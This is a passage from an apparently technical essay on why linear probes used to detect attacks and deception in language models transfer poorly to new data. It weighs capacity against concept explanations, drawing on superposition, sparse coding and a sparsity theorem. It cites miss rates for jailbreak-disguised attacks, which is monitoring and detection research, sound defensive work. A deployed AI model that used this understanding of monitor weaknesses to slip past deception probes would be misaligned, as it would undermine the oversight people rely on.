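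The probe's direction was therefore still of some use on long prompts, which mildly favours the concept explanation. The results fit the capacity explanation less well. The third probe has small nonlinear layers and several attention heads, so it can fit more than the linear ones, yet it missed few attacks and raised few false alarms. It also missed only 2.41% of short attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, compared with 70.48% for the linear average. Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting on their validation sets, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

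### When a linear probe can fit too little

There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to fail on new data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, so every concept is represented linearly. But the directions can't all be perpendicular, so a linear probe may be unable to read one concept without interference from the others.

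Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 1), and we want to detect the first. In the source data, the first and second concepts occur together at (1, 1), and the second and third at (−2, 2). A max-margin probe puts its boundary halfway between these points. In the target data, the first and third concepts occur together at (−1, 1). This point is closer to the source example without the first concept, so the probe wrongly classifies that concept as absent. A method given the three directions and the number of concepts present, two, could identify the pair from the activation.

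Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how many dimensions are needed if there are a million concepts and 100 are present at once. If the unknown constants in the theory equal 1, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. Many language models have widths of a few thousand.

They tested this on artificial data with held-out combinations of concepts. Their nonlinear method is sparse coding, which searches separately for the few concepts that best explain each activation. With up to 500 concepts, it reached a target accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. When they supplied the true directions, accuracy stayed near 0.97 even with 10,000 concepts, but when the method had to learn the directions, it fell behind the linear probe as the number of concepts grew.

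In these experiments, limited capacity made the probe worse on new combinations, the opposite of what the capacity explanation predicts. The results also favour the view that the choice of directions matters, because wrong directions were the main obstacle for sparse coding and SAEs. However, these results come from artificial data. The tests on real language models used the same kind of data for training and testing, and on Gemma-2-2B sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy and the linear probe 95.6%.

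### Is choosing a subspace a form of regularization?

A defender of the capacity explanation can reply that restricting a probe to 14 or 19 components is itself regularization. It prevents the probe from fitting cues in the excluded directions, and if those are the cues that fail in the target, the restriction explains the better transfer.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, provide a theorem that supports part of this reply. Suppose there are n features and the true rule depends on at most k of them. Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of training examples needed for an error of at most ε is

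(d + k log n)/ε

where d is the largest number of examples that a classifier using k given features can label in every possible way. The term k log n is the price of searching for the right features. With this many examples, every k-feature classifier that fits the training data is very likely to have an error of at most ε on the source. The same guarantee extends to any target with the same joint distribution of the features that the classifier or the true rule uses. The other features may change arbitrarily. Using fewer features therefore means that less has to stay the same.

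The condition about the target matters as much as the number of features. Both probes in the two-number example use one feature, but the theorem covers only the probe that reads instruction-following, because that feature has the same distribution in the source and the target. The theorem doesn't cover the probe that reads length, because the relation between length and instruction-following reverses between the source and the target.

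The explicit bound in Aaronson and colleagues is also too loose to show that choosing 14 components out of 100 reduces capacity. The bound is 4d + 10k ln n, or about 705 for a linear probe on the 14 chosen components. A linear probe on all 100 components has a capacity of only 101 by the same measure. The theorem's second version allows any small subspace instead of a subset of listed features. This doesn't restrict a linear probe at all, because the probe reads a single direction and can always choose a subspace that contains it.

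Restricting a probe to a subspace therefore limits it only if something other than the probe's ordinary training on the source determines the subspace. The greedy search used target labels to choose it. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components from 100, so the choice can carry up to 55 bits of information about the target, compared with one bit for the sign of a random direction. The description-based choice used what GPT-5-mini had learned about deception.

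Both choices can reasonably be called regularization, since they exclude some solutions that fit the source data. But an ordinary weight penalty requires no information about deception, and the high-variance subsets were just as small. If regularization includes selecting features because they are likely to mean the same thing in other data, the capacity explanation also requires the model to have such features, which is the main claim of the weaker concept explanation.
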